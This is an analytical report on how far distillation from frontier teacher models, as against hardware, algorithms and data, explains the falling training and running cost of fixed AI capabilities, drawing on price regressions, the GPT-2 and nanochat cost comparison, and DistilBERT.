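# How much of the falling cost of a fixed AI capability depends on frontier models as teachers

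## What is the trailing edge, and how can a teacher model lower its cost?

The trailing edge of artificial intelligence consists of the cheapest models that match what the best models could do at some earlier date. Frontier models are the most capable models at a given time, and they keep getting more expensive to build. *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI, reports that their training costs grow by a factor of 3.5 each year. Meanwhile, the cost of matching what an earlier frontier model could do falls.

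To measure that fall, an analyst tracks the price of a fixed capability, which is a set level of performance, usually a score on a benchmark (a standard collection of test questions or tasks). For example, when OpenAI trained its language model GPT-2 in 2019, the training took a week on 32 of Google's chips and cost about $43,000. In January 2026 the programmer Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2026), trained a model that beat GPT-2's score on CORE, a measure that combines 22 tests. The training took three hours on eight newer chips and cost about $73, roughly 1/600 of the original cost.

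### Training cost and running cost

A language model is a program with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, its parameters, which predicts the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a text. Training adjusts the parameters until the predictions improve. The work involved, called training compute, grows with the size of the model and the amount of text:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

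Compute is measured in single arithmetic operations, or FLOPs, and a model's active parameters are those it uses on each token. A developer pays the training cost once, but running the finished model costs money at every use, roughly in proportion to its active parameters and the number of tokens it reads and writes. A company can spread its training bill over all its users, but as Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) points out, it cannot do the same with the running cost.

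Training cost limits who can build a model with a given capability, and running cost limits who can afford to use it. One can fall without the other. A developer may spend more on training a small model to save money each time it is used, and a model that reasons at length before answering can be cheap to train but expensive to run. Epoch AI gives an example of falling running cost from FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used 43 million output tokens to score about 27%. That December, GPT-5.2 needed only 5 million to reach the same score. Each token from GPT-5.2 cost more, so the total running cost fell by only a factor of about three. These figures don't include the cost of training either model.

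### Why the cost falls

Better chips perform more arithmetic per dollar. Better algorithms, such as the Transformer design behind today's language models, get more performance out of each operation. Engineers also keep finding ways to run a given model more efficiently. Better data helps too, because a model learns more from a clear explanation than from a page of advertising.

The price customers pay also includes a profit margin, which competition can reduce without any technical change. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, tried to remove this effect by analyzing open-weight models separately. Anyone can download these models' trained parameters, so many companies can sell access to the same model, and none can charge much above cost for long.

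The remaining source is distillation, in which a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Distillation can reduce either factor in the formula above. The student may need fewer training tokens because each one carries more useful information, or a smaller student may reach a score that used to require a larger model. A smaller student is also cheaper to run.

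Accounts of the decline in cost rarely treat teacher models as a separate cause. In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz attribute falling training costs only to hardware and algorithms, so any help from a teacher would count as an algorithmic gain under their account. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) classes distillation as a data improvement and proposes that it is the main reason running costs have fallen, but its author disclaims expertise in the subject and offers no experiment to support the proposal. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* makes the more modest claim that once a model with some capability exists, it can write training data for smaller models, so catching up may be faster than advancing the frontier.

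### The stages of training

Pretraining comes first and usually uses the most text. The model trains on trillions of tokens, many of them from the web, learning to predict each token from those before it. It picks up grammar, facts and some ability to reason, but does not yet reliably follow instructions.

Post-training makes the resulting model useful. Developers fine-tune it on examples of good answers, then often apply reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own attempts and training makes the better ones more likely. Some developers add a middle stage of training on specialised material such as code.

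Developers use reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) when a program can check the result. The model attempts a mathematics problem with a known answer, or writes code that must pass a set of tests, and the checker returns a reward for success. RLVR needs no teacher, so it is the obvious alternative to distillation for reasoning skills. Its weakness is that a wrong answer after several pages of working receives a single low reward, which does not identify the step that went wrong.

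### How a teacher enters training

A teacher can contribute at any of these stages. The routes differ in what a developer must be able to get out of it.

| Route | What the teacher supplies | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Matching probabilities | A probability for every possible next token | Internals: the weights, or full probabilities read from them |
| Fine-tuning on answers or reasoning traces | Worked examples | Text only |
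| Pretraining on synthetic data | New or rephrased documents | Text only |
| On-policy distillation | Grades for the student's own attempts | Token probabilities in the standard form, text only in a coarser one |
| Labelling and filtering | Scores or labels for existing data | Text only |

Matching probabilities is the oldest of these methods in modern AI. Quanta Magazine's *How Distillation Makes AI Models Smaller and Cheaper* traces it to a 2015 paper by three Google researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton. They worked with image classifiers. An ordinary label identifies a picture only as a dog, whereas a teacher model might assign 30% to dog, 20% to cat, 5% to cow and 0.5% to car. A student model trained on those probabilities also learns that dogs look a lot like cats and very little like cars.

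For a language model the same procedure applies at every position in a text. Given a prompt *x* and the tokens so far, the teacher assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary, the student does likewise, and training reduces the gap between them:

$$\text{loss} = \sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<i}) \,\|\, p_{\text{student}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<i})\big)$$

Here *y* with the subscript stands for the tokens before position *i*, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, with zero meaning they are identical. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) explains that the developer needs the teacher's full probabilities and that both models must divide text into the same tokens. The strongest closed models usually meet neither requirement, so this method suits companies shrinking their own models and anyone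 working from open weights.

Fine-tuning on answers requires much less from the teacher. The developer sends it questions, keeps the good replies and trains the student to reproduce them token by token. With enough samples, this has the same target as matching probabilities, because text drawn from the teacher reflects its probabilities, according to *On-Policy Distillation*, a technical article from the American AI company Thinking Machines. The training set can be small. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes a project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University that selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had a second OpenAI model translate them, and assembled 10,750 examples to further train Qwen2.5-72B, a Chinese open-weight model.

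The most useful replies include a reasoning trace, the working that a model writes before its final answer. Companies that sell reasoning models typically hide the full trace from users, as Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) notes, and some users try to recover it. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses the Chinese developer DeepSeek of asking its model Claude to reconstruct in writing the reasoning behind a finished response. How much a teacher's text alone can help therefore depends on whether it includes the reasoning.

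Copying has drawbacks. The student learns the teacher's style along with its decisions, so a small model spends part of its training on phrasing that doesn't improve accuracy. The student also trains only on situations that arise in the teacher's own answers. If it makes an early mistake that the teacher would never make, it has no example of how to recover, and the error compounds over a long answer.

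Developers can also use synthetic data in pretraining. They prompt the teacher to write explanations, exercises or dialogues, or to rewrite a web page more clearly, then mix the output into the general text. A rewritten page takes most of its facts from the original and its organisation and wording from the teacher, while text written without a source page takes its facts from the teacher too. Neither method changes the student's training procedure, so the teacher's contribution is easy to mistake for an ordinary improvement in data.

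On-policy distillation starts from the student's own attempts. Thinking Machines describes the usual procedure:

1. The student writes an answer to a prompt.
2. The teacher reads that answer and computes how probable it finds each token the student chose.
3. Each token receives a reward equal to the logarithm of the teacher's probability minus the logarithm of the student's.
4. Training makes well-rewarded tokens more likely and heavily penalised ones less so.

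One of the company's examples is a question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The correct answer is zero because the ice cubes melt, but the student treated the question as plain arithmetic. The teacher's probabilities penalised the tokens that began the mistaken lines of reasoning, but not the wrong final answer, which was predictable from the preceding tokens. Under RLVR, a checker would have scored only the final answer.

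This procedure needs the teacher's probability for each token, but not its probabilities for every alternative. A developer who can see only the teacher's text can still get coarser feedback. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) analyses a setting where the teacher writes its own responses to a prompt and the developer uses them to judge the student's. A simpler method is to ask the teacher to grade responses against a list of criteria, which Anthropic says DeepSeek did with Claude.

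Labelling and filtering leave the fewest traces, because the student can be trained without any text the teacher wrote. For example, *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) used Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, to score 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational quality. A small classifier trained on those scores then filtered 15 trillion tokens of web text down to 1.3 trillion. A model trained on the filtered text matched the final score of one trained on a rival dataset, Matrix, on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, with almost ten times fewer tokens.

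*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* says that Karpathy's $73 run trained on that dataset, FineWeb-Edu, and guesses that better data accounts for a factor of eight in the 600-fold fall. So a teacher model contributed even to this textbook case of cheaper training. The guess does not show how much of the factor of eight is due to Llama's scores, or how much a filter built from human judgements would have achieved.

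### Teachers that are not stronger models

Distillation does not always involve a larger model or an outside company. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) reviews the training recipes of recent models and finds that teachers are often the same size as the student. DeepSeek-V4's developers used reinforcement learning to train a separate specialist for each domain, then merged the specialists into one model through on-policy distillation. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, used a model with a hint in its prompt to teach the same model without the hint.

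A developer can do all of this without access to a rival's model, so the word "distillation" in a technical report is poor evidence that a model depended on the frontier. Dependence here means that the teacher already has a capability that the student's developer could not have produced as cheaply alone. Google's Gemma 3, which learned from a larger Google model, is closer to that case, though Google paid for both.

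### Why the answer matters

If teacher models drive the decline, others can replicate a capability cheaply only after somebody has paid for a frontier model and they have access to it. A company could then slow the developers behind it by keeping its best model private or by stopping them from collecting its answers in bulk. The cost would keep falling whatever the leading companies do if the decline comes from chips, algorithms and ordinary data instead. Heim and Pilz reach this second conclusion, arguing that a new capability spreads after a usually short delay even when its developer declines to share the model. But their analysis leaves out teacher models, so it cannot show how much longer the delay would be without them.

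In a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne in November 2026, a US official said Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Later that month, The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cited an unnamed source who partly blamed better safeguards against distillation for the delay to the next flagship model from the Chinese company Z.AI.

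Anthropic, which sells access to its models and supports limits on chip exports to China, says rivals' advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American systems. It counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude by three Chinese developers, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That count measures how much text the developers collected, but not how much worse or more expensive their models would have been without it.

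## How fast is the cost falling, and how much of the fall is hardware?

Gundlach and colleagues (revised March 2026) estimate that the price of running a language model at a fixed level of performance fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 each year between April 2024 and October 2025. After they removed the effects of profit margins and cheaper chips as well as they could, the price still fell by a factor of about 3 each year. That remaining fall combines any help from teacher models with every other improvement that isn't hardware.

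### The price of a benchmark run

The researchers took their prices from Artificial Analysis, a company that tracks what providers charge for each model. Its old prices are hard to obtain, so they read them from snapshots in the Internet Archive and used the cheapest provider's price for each model. They took each model's benchmark score and the number of tokens it used from Epoch AI's records, then multiplied the tokens by their price to get the cost of running the whole benchmark.

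They did this for three benchmarks. The largest sample has 138 prices for 93 models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The other two are OTIS Mock AIME, which contains competition mathematics problems, and SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real bugs in software.

Comparing prices per token would be misleading because models need different numbers of tokens, as o4-mini and GPT-5.2 did on FrontierMath. An earlier Epoch AI analysis that did use token prices found declines of 9× to 900× a year, including 40× a year for matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions. By February 2026, Epoch AI no longer considered that analysis ideal evidence, partly because it didn't account for reasoning models, and put the trend at very roughly 5–10× a year. Gundlach and colleagues also attribute their lower figure to having data that start later, and so miss any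 steep early price cuts, and to having almost ten times as many models per benchmark.

A regression separates the passage of time from differences in quality:

$$\ln(\text{price}) = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\operatorname{logit}(\text{score}) + \beta_2\,t$$

Here *t* is the date in years, and β₂ gives the yearly change in price between models with the same score. If β₂ is −1.67, for example, the price falls by a factor of e^1.67, or 5.3, each year. The logit of a score *Y* is ln(*Y*/(1 − *Y*)). It stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where one percentage point represents a larger change in ability.

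The main results use only models on the price-performance frontier, meaning no earlier model had both a better score and a lower price. The table gives the yearly fall in price at a fixed score, with 90% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Benchmark | All models | Open-weight models | Open-weight, after hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 5.3× (2.4–11.5) | 4.6× (2.2–9.6) | 3.2× (1.5–6.8) |
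| OTIS Mock AIME | 11.7× (5.3–25.9) | 4.7× (1.9–11.3) | 3.3× (1.4–7.9) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7× (0.7–32.2) | too few models | too few models |

The intervals are wide. The one for SWE-bench Verified, which is based on 13 observations, includes a rise in price. The intervals are probably still too narrow, because the regression treats several prices of the same model as independent observations.

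The result also depends heavily on the frontier filter. Across all open-weight models, the price of a given GPQA-Diamond score fell by only 1.2× a year, which is less than the gain from hardware alone. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that many developers were optimising for something else, such as speed or skills that the benchmark doesn't cover. The filter admits only models that improved on their predecessors in score or price, so it builds some price decline into the sample. It is still the right filter for the trailing edge, which consists of the cheapest models at each level. But the 3× figure applies only to the best-value models, and a typical new open-weight model offered a much smaller improvement.

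The rate also varies with the level of performance. Prices fell by 31× a year for models in the highest band of GPQA-Diamond scores and by 1.7× a year in the lowest. Gundlach and colleagues mention heavier use of distillation as a possible reason, along with mixture-of-experts designs, which use only some of a model's parameters on each token, but they test neither. Timing may explain part of the difference. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, calls this kind of measure "expenditure at fixed score" and points out that it is finite only if the model can reach the score. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the record-holding model rose by 3–18× a year, so a newly reached score starts out expensive, which leaves more room for its price to fall.

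### Removing margins and hardware

Counting only open-weight models, which is meant to remove the effect of profit margins, cuts the yearly fall on competition mathematics from 11.7× to 4.7×. Shrinking margins may explain some of that gap. Gundlach and colleagues suspect that competition caused a sudden price drop among closed models in the middle band of GPQA-Diamond scores, which open-weight models didn't share. But closed and open-weight models also come from different developers, whose technical progress may differ, so the gap doesn't measure margins alone.

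To remove the effect of hardware, the researchers divided the open-weight figures by the yearly fall in the cost of computation. They took this fall to be 30%, which is a factor of 1/0.7, or 1.43. Dividing 4.6 by 1.43 gives 3.2.

Because these factors multiply, their shares of the total have to come from logarithms if they are to add up to 100%:

$$\text{log share} = \frac{\ln(\text{factor})}{\ln(\text{total decline})}$$

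Hardware's log share of the 4.6× fall is ln 1.43 / ln 4.6, or 23%.

The division contains a small error. In the Epoch AI analysis behind the 30% figure, performance per dollar improves by around 30% each year. That is a factor of 1.3, not 1.43, and would leave a remainder of 3.5×. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which gives the 3.2× estimate half the weight in its measure of efficiency progress, also puts the hardware part at about 1.3×.

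Newer data show faster hardware progress. Epoch AI divided the combined computing performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter by the money spent on them. Performance per dollar grew by 49% a year from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 36–66%. It grew by about 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as spending shifted to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The faster growth overlaps with most of the period that Gundlach and colleagues studied, so the choice of hardware figure affects what remains after they account for hardware.

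| Hardware measure | Yearly factor | Hardware's log share of 4.6× | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance per dollar up 30% | 1.30× | 17% | 3.5× |
| Cost of computation down 30% (Gundlach and colleagues) | 1.43× | 23% | 3.2× |
| Chips bought 2023–2025 (Epoch AI) | 1.49× | 26% | 3.1× |
| Chips bought in 2025 against 2024 (Epoch AI) | 1.91× | 42% | 2.4× |

The last row probably overstates the hardware gain, because companies also serve models on chips they bought in earlier years. Even so, the remainder ranges only from 2.4× to 3.5×, much narrower than the 1.5–6.8× range from uncertainty about the price trend.

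These hardware measures all use the purchase price of new chips, which can differ from the cost of using a chip. In 2026 a shortage of new chips pushed up the rent on old ones. 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, reported that Nvidia's H100, launched in 2022, rented for $3.28 an hour in early September, 22% more than a month earlier. By mid-October the transaction rate was $2.74 and the median advertised rate was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Eastmoney's *直击英伟达财报电话会 Token降价、旧芯片涨租* (2026) reports that some customers were renewing leases on chips of the H100's generation at up to twice the original price, while the price users paid per token kept falling. For those customers, hardware was pushing costs up, so dividing the total fall in cost by a hardware gain would understate the part not due to hardware.

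### What the remaining 3× contains

Gundlach and colleagues call the remainder "algorithmic", but they use the word for all technical progress other than hardware, explicitly including distillation and better data. The remainder also includes software that serves more users from the same chips, and overtraining, in which a developer trains a small model on far more text than would be economical if training were the only expense.

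The 3.2× is therefore only an upper bound on the teachers' contribution. If the other ingredients did not raise costs, teachers could account for anything from none to all of it. Steven Byrnes proposes in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that distillation explains most of the trend. These prices are consistent with both his proposal and the opposite view.

The bound has little outside support. Gundlach and colleagues compare their result with a study that found a 3.1× gain in energy efficiency with hardware held fixed. But that gain built up between 2023 and 2025, so it is only about 1.8× a year.

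### From GPT-2 to nanochat

For training costs, the best-documented comparison is the one between GPT-2 and nanochat, the open training program behind Karpathy's $73 run. The two bills, as Karpathy works them out in the post quoted by Willison, are simple rental calculations:

- GPT-2 in 2019: 32 of Google's TPU v3 processors × 168 hours × $8 an hour ≈ $43,000
- nanochat in January 2026: 8 H100s × 3.04 hours × $3 an hour ≈ $73

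Spread over seven years, the 600-fold fall averages 2.5× a year, the seventh root of 600. Byrnes suggests how four kinds of improvement could combine to produce the total:

| Source of the saving | Factor | Log share |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware: cheaper computation | 6× | 28% |
| Learning algorithms: better model designs and training methods | 5× | 25% |
| System optimisation: code that makes fuller use of the chips | 2.5× | 14% |
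| Data: curated educational text in place of pages linked from Reddit | 8× | 33% |

This split is a guess. Byrnes writes that he didn't check it in detail, and he chose the four factors to multiply to 600, so their product isn't evidence for any of them. Only the hardware factor rests on a measured trend, growth of 30% a year compounded over seven years. The largest factor is data. He argues that better text must matter a great deal because the CORE score tests reasoning and knowledge, but he cites no experiment that isolates its effect.

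*Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* gives a rival account, based on Karpathy's earlier replication of GPT-2, which cost $672 in 2024. The original cost was about $50,000, so the total fall is 74×. The article attributes about 10× to hardware and 3× to using fewer operations, which leaves a little over 2× for better use of the chips. Hardware then accounts for 53% of the fall on a log scale, nearly twice its share in Byrnes's split.

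The two accounts also disagree about data. The 3× saving in operations came partly from better text and partly from avoiding GPT-2's repeated passes over the same text. The article estimates the gain from data quality alone at 2–4×, at most half of Byrnes's figure. It also warns that its inputs could be wrong by a factor of four, which is enough to cancel the gain from making better use of the chips.

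Much of the disagreement about hardware comes from a single number. The article credits the H100 with 1,979 trillion operations a second. The chip reaches that speed in ordinary use only with eight-bit numbers, and with 16-bit numbers it manages about half as much. Google's older processor, at 420 trillion operations a second, used 16-bit numbers. A like-for-like comparison at nanochat's rental price gives:

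$$\frac{990 / \$3}{420 / \$8} \approx 6.3$$

The hardware factor of 6.3× is close to Byrnes's 6×. Using the eight-bit speed instead would double it to 12.6× and raise its log share from 29% to 40%. The $73 run did not use eight-bit arithmetic, so 6.3× is the better figure for this example.

Matching GPT-2 has become cheaper since January 2026. The leaderboard in Karpathy's *nanochat* (2025) shows training time falling from 3.04 hours to 2.02 by 4 March. RepoPilot, a website that analyses software projects, lists a record of 1.65 hours on 14 March. At $24 an hour for eight H100s, that run cost about $40, bringing the total fall to roughly 1,100×. The chips were the same throughout, so hardware's log share fell from 28% to 26%.

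The March run of 2.02 hours also replaced the training text with ClimbMix, a dataset from Nvidia. It took 27% less time than the previous record, the largest saving from any single step on the leaderboard up to that date. A split based on the January run therefore applies to a recipe that its developers have dropped, along with the training text that was filtered with the help of Llama's scores.

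The headline ratio also depends on the type of rental. Karpathy's documentation says that the two-hour run, which costs $48 at the normal rate, can cost about $15 on spare capacity that the provider can reclaim at any time. Using that price would raise the ratio to nearly 2,900× without any technical change.

The comparison probably exaggerates general progress for two other reasons. Nanochat's contributors adjust their recipe until it just passes GPT-2's score on CORE, a benchmark introduced years after OpenAI built GPT-2. They also know in advance that the target is reachable and roughly how large a model it takes. Neither bill includes the experiments before the final run.

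### Where hardware blurs into software

Hardware's contribution is still the easiest to separate out. Chips have published speeds and market prices, and an operation costs the same whether the training text came from a web page or from a teacher. Experimenters can also hold the chips fixed. In the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest described by METR (2026), every entrant trains a small language model on eight H100s, so newer chips can't account for later records. Counting operations instead of dollars similarly removes the effect of better hardware.

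The boundary is least clear for low-precision arithmetic. A chip can work faster on numbers with fewer bits because it has less data to move and needs smaller circuits for each operation. But the chip must have circuits for that format, and engineers must write training code that tolerates the rounding errors. For example, nanochat's code uses a 16-bit format by default on an H100 and 32-bit arithmetic on older Nvidia chips that don't support that format.

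Hardware statistics differ in how they count this gain. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses 32-bit speeds throughout, so it leaves out most of the benefit of lower precision. Epoch AI's newer series multiplies each chip's speed by the number of bits. A chip that runs twice as fast at half the precision therefore shows no improvement, and any saving from the lower precision is counted in the "algorithmic" remainder. A statistic based on each chip's fastest advertised format would count that saving as a hardware improvement.

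A chip's advertised speed can also be far from the speed a developer gets. When Karpathy added eight-bit arithmetic to nanochat in February 2026, the chips' rated speed doubled, but training time fell by only 4%. He changed the size of the model in the same step, so the 4% doesn't measure the effect of eight-bit arithmetic alone.

Chip-specific code raises a similar problem. Byrnes imagines a company that uses 60% of its chips' theoretical speed. It buys more chips, the connections between them become a bottleneck, and utilisation drops to 40%. Its engineers then rewrite the code and bring utilisation back to 60%. The company might record a 1.5× algorithmic gain, while an outsider would see only that it had more chips and used them as well as before. Anyone who multiplied the company's 1.5× by the growth in its computing power would count the same improvement twice. These gains are also limited,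 because utilisation can't exceed 100%.

Peak arithmetic speed may be an especially poor guide to how much hardware has lowered the cost of serving models. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6× in a year, while its computing capacity had grown 2.6×. These figures measure total capacity, not cost, but they suggest that adjusting for peak speed alone leaves some of the benefit of newer systems in the part of the fall in cost not attributed to hardware.

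Neither a faster chip nor code that makes better use of it requires a stronger model to learn from, so an analyst studying the role of teachers can remove both together without drawing an exact boundary between them. In Byrnes's split of the GPT-2 example, hardware and system optimisation together account for 15×, or 42% of the total on a log scale. The other 40× comes from learning algorithms and data. No comparable figure exists for the software that serves open-weight models, so for running costs its contribution stays in the 3× remainder, along with any from teachers.

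## What would a teacher's share of the decline mean?

To measure a teacher's share of the decline, an analyst compares what a capability costs with what it would have cost without the teacher. If matching an earlier frontier model costs $2 million today and would cost $10 million without a teacher, the teacher multiplier is 5×. The analyst has to estimate the $10 million, and the estimate depends on which teachers are assumed to be missing and what developers would do instead.

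### Three worlds without a teacher

| Imagined world | What developers lose | What they keep |
|---|---|---|
| No model outputs at all | Every answer, document, score or probability from another model | Human text and labels, and reinforcement learning on the student's own attempts |
| No outputs from other developers | Rivals' models, including open-weight ones | Their own larger or specialised models as teachers |
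| No outputs from current frontier models | The best models of the day | Older and weaker models from any developer |

Whether a student can appear to depend on its teacher varies between these worlds. Google could still use Gemma 3's teacher if developers lost access only to each other's outputs, because Google owns both models. Hugging Face would lose the Llama-3-70B scores used to build FineWeb-Edu in that world, but it would keep them if only current frontier models were unavailable, since Llama-3-70B is now far behind the frontier.

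Training on outputs from a developer's own models greatly affects running costs. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) treats OpenAI's "mini" models as students of its larger ones, plausibly with several times fewer parameters. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time, although the mini models do noticeably worse on some benchmarks. A price trend that includes such models contains a teacher effect that a rule against copying rivals' models would not remove.

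Losing access to current frontier models might matter less for the trailing edge than it seems, because several older models may already have the capabilities being taught. It would matter most just after a new capability appears, when only one or two models could teach it.

All of these worlds still have frontier companies. Developers also copy published ideas, hire each other's researchers and learn from a rival's success that a goal is reachable. For example, Epoch AI notes that a small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, a model that predicts protein structures, within seven months of its release and with limited public information. Comparing today's costs with those in a world without frontier companies would count this kind of help as part of the teachers' share.

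The analyst must also decide whether to assume that developers adapt. The teacher multiplier measures the loss if a developer removes the teacher and changes nothing else, but a real developer would look for substitutes. Companies already spend billions of dollars a year on data from human experts, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, and they could buy more of it or spend more on reinforcement learning. The multiplier therefore tends to overstate what a developer would lose in the long run.

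The teacher's share also varies by capability. When DeepSeek trained Qwen2.5 models on the outputs of its reasoning model R1, the apparent saving in pretraining compute was several-fold on GPQA-Diamond and more than a hundredfold on MATH, a set of competition problems. Epoch AI considers that contrast suspicious and guesses that the saving across a broad range of skills is several-fold.

### Why the order matters

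Even after we choose the imagined world, a teacher's share can have more than one value. The table uses an invented capability and two improvements, a teacher and a new training recipe that includes every other change. It gives the cost of reaching the capability in each case.

| | Without a teacher | With a teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Old recipe | 100 | 20 |
| New recipe | 25 | 2.5 |

The total fall, from 100 to 2.5, is 40×. If the analyst adds the teacher first, it cuts the cost from 100 to 20, a factor of 5. If the new recipe comes first, the teacher cuts the cost from 25 to 2.5, a factor of 10. The log shares differ accordingly:

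$$\frac{\ln 5}{\ln 40} = 44\% \qquad\qquad \frac{\ln 10}{\ln 40} = 62\%$$

The gap arises because each improvement makes the other more effective. Alone, they cut the cost by 5× and 4×, which multiply to 20×. The remaining factor of 2 appears only when a developer uses both. For example, the new recipe might let the student handle longer texts, and so learn from reasoning traces that were previously too long.

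Improvements can also overlap. A teacher that scores web pages and a better filter built by hand would remove many of the same bad pages. If the cost with both were 10 instead of 2.5, the cost would fall 10× in total, and the teacher's share would be 70% if it were added first and 40% if it were added last. Ablations of the Transformer's later refinements show that some gains in real training recipes don't multiply.

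The Shapley method, from game theory, averages an improvement's contribution over every order in which the improvements could be added. In the 40× example it gives the teacher 53% and the recipe 47%, or factors of 7.1× and 5.7×. These multiply to 40×, so nothing is left over or counted twice. But the method requires the cost of every combination of improvements. Two improvements require four costs, while ten require 1,024, and nobody has done that many full-scale training runs.

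The average also doesn't correspond to any actual situation. If developers lost their teachers tomorrow, they would keep the new recipe, so the relevant figure would be 10×. The 5× figure measures how much a teacher would have helped under the old recipe. The Shapley share is useful for dividing credit, but it would understate the immediate loss in this example and overstate it in the example with overlap.

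Cheaper hardware mostly avoids this problem, because it cuts the bill by the same factor whichever recipe the developer uses.

### A large gain is not always a growing one

A teacher can make a capability much cheaper every year without making its cost fall any faster. Let *M* be the teacher multiplier in a given year. Then:

$$\text{yearly fall with teachers} = \text{yearly fall without teachers} \times \frac{M_{\text{this year}}}{M_{\text{last year}}}$$

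If *M* is 5 in both years, the last factor is 1. Teachers make costs five times lower in both years but add nothing to the yearly decline. If *M* grows from 5 to 10, teachers add a factor of 2 to that year's decline. If the decline remaining after accounting for hardware was 3.2× that year, the teachers' share of it would be 60% on a log scale.

The distinction helps clarify an exchange over Byrnes's proposal about falling running costs. He reasons that as the largest models improve, the small models distilled from them improve too, and pass thresholds that used to require a bigger model. A commenter replied that distillation gives a single large gain when developers first adopt it and nothing further, because the gap between Google's small Gemini Flash models and its large Gemini Pro models presumably stays about the same from one generation to the next.

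Byrnes answered with an example in which Alice distils an older version of Anthropic's Claude Opus into a model with 100 billion parameters, and Bob distils a newer version into one with 40 billion. Bob compresses his teacher more, but he starts from a better one, so the two students might get the same scores. The cost of running a model at that level of performance would then have fallen by roughly 2.5×. The commenter accepted that this was consistent with the measured trend.

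The example shows how costs can fall while developers keep using the same distillation method. It doesn't show that teachers caused the fall, because it leaves out how large a model would have had to be to reach the same scores without a teacher. Suppose that in Alice's time that size was 200 billion parameters.

| What happened to models without teachers | Size needed in Alice's time | Size needed in Bob's time | Change in the teacher multiplier |
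|---|---|---|---|
| They improved as fast as the students | 200 billion | 80 billion | 2× to 2× |
| They did not improve | 200 billion | 200 billion | 2× to 5× |

In the first row, better recipes explain the whole 2.5×, and in the second row teachers do. Neither Byrnes nor the commenter offers evidence on which row is closer to the truth. If the newer teacher is better because its developer found better algorithms or bought better human data, others could in principle use the same methods on small models directly. If it is better mainly because the developer used more compute, a small model can benefit from that only by learning from the large one.

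An analyst could also test Byrnes's proposal by checking whether the teacher multiplier grows fast enough. To supply more than half of a 3× yearly fall on a log scale, it has to grow by more than √3, or about 1.7×, each year. At that rate, it would be about 16 times its starting value after five years. Students of a given size would have to keep learning more from their teachers, and small models seem limited in how much they can learn. On AIME, a mathematics competition, Epoch AI lists scores of 72.6% for a 32-billion-parameter student of DeepSeek-R1 and 28.9% for one with 1.5 billion.

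The commenter and Byrnes could both be right, the commenter about the long run and Byrnes about the recent past. A one-time gain of 5× within the 18 months of Gundlach and colleagues' price data would look like a fall of 2.9× a year, close to their whole remainder of 3.2×. DeepSeek released R1, with reasoning traces that anyone could copy, in January 2025, about halfway through that period. If developers drove the trend by adopting such traces, the trend should slow once most of them are using them.

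### Leaving the teacher off the bill

Statistics on training compute usually cover only the model that a developer releases. Epoch AI points out that this omits the compute that went into any larger model used to distill it or to generate synthetic data for it. When an analyst measures progress with the understated figure, distillation shows up as a large gain in efficiency.

DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, is a common example. Its teacher was BERT, a Google model that learned language by filling in missing words. In *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT*, Sanh, Debut and colleagues (2019) trained a student with 40% fewer parameters than BERT. It ran 60% faster and scored 77.0 on GLUE, a set of nine language tests, which was 97% of BERT's score of 79.5.

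Epoch AI adds that training DistilBERT took only 3% of the compute used to train BERT, a 30- to 40-fold reduction. It appears to have confused BERT with RoBERTa, a later and much more heavily trained relative. Sanh and colleagues report training DistilBERT on eight Nvidia V100 chips for about 90 hours, or 720 chip-hours, and compare this with RoBERTa, which took 1,024 V100s for a day. DistilBERT therefore used 2.9% as many chip-hours as RoBERTa. The paper gives no training compute for BERT itself, so it doesn't support Epoch AI's claim.

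DistilBERT also started with some of its teacher's parameters. Sanh and colleagues built it by copying every second layer of BERT, which Google had already paid to train. Starting from random parameters instead lowered the GLUE score by 3.69 points, more than removing any one part of the training objective did. Removing the part that trained the student to match BERT's probabilities lowered it by 2.96 points. A developer who can only buy answers from a closed model gets neither the parameters nor the probabilities. Every run in the comparison used BERT in some way, so we can't calculate a teacher multiplier from the experiment.

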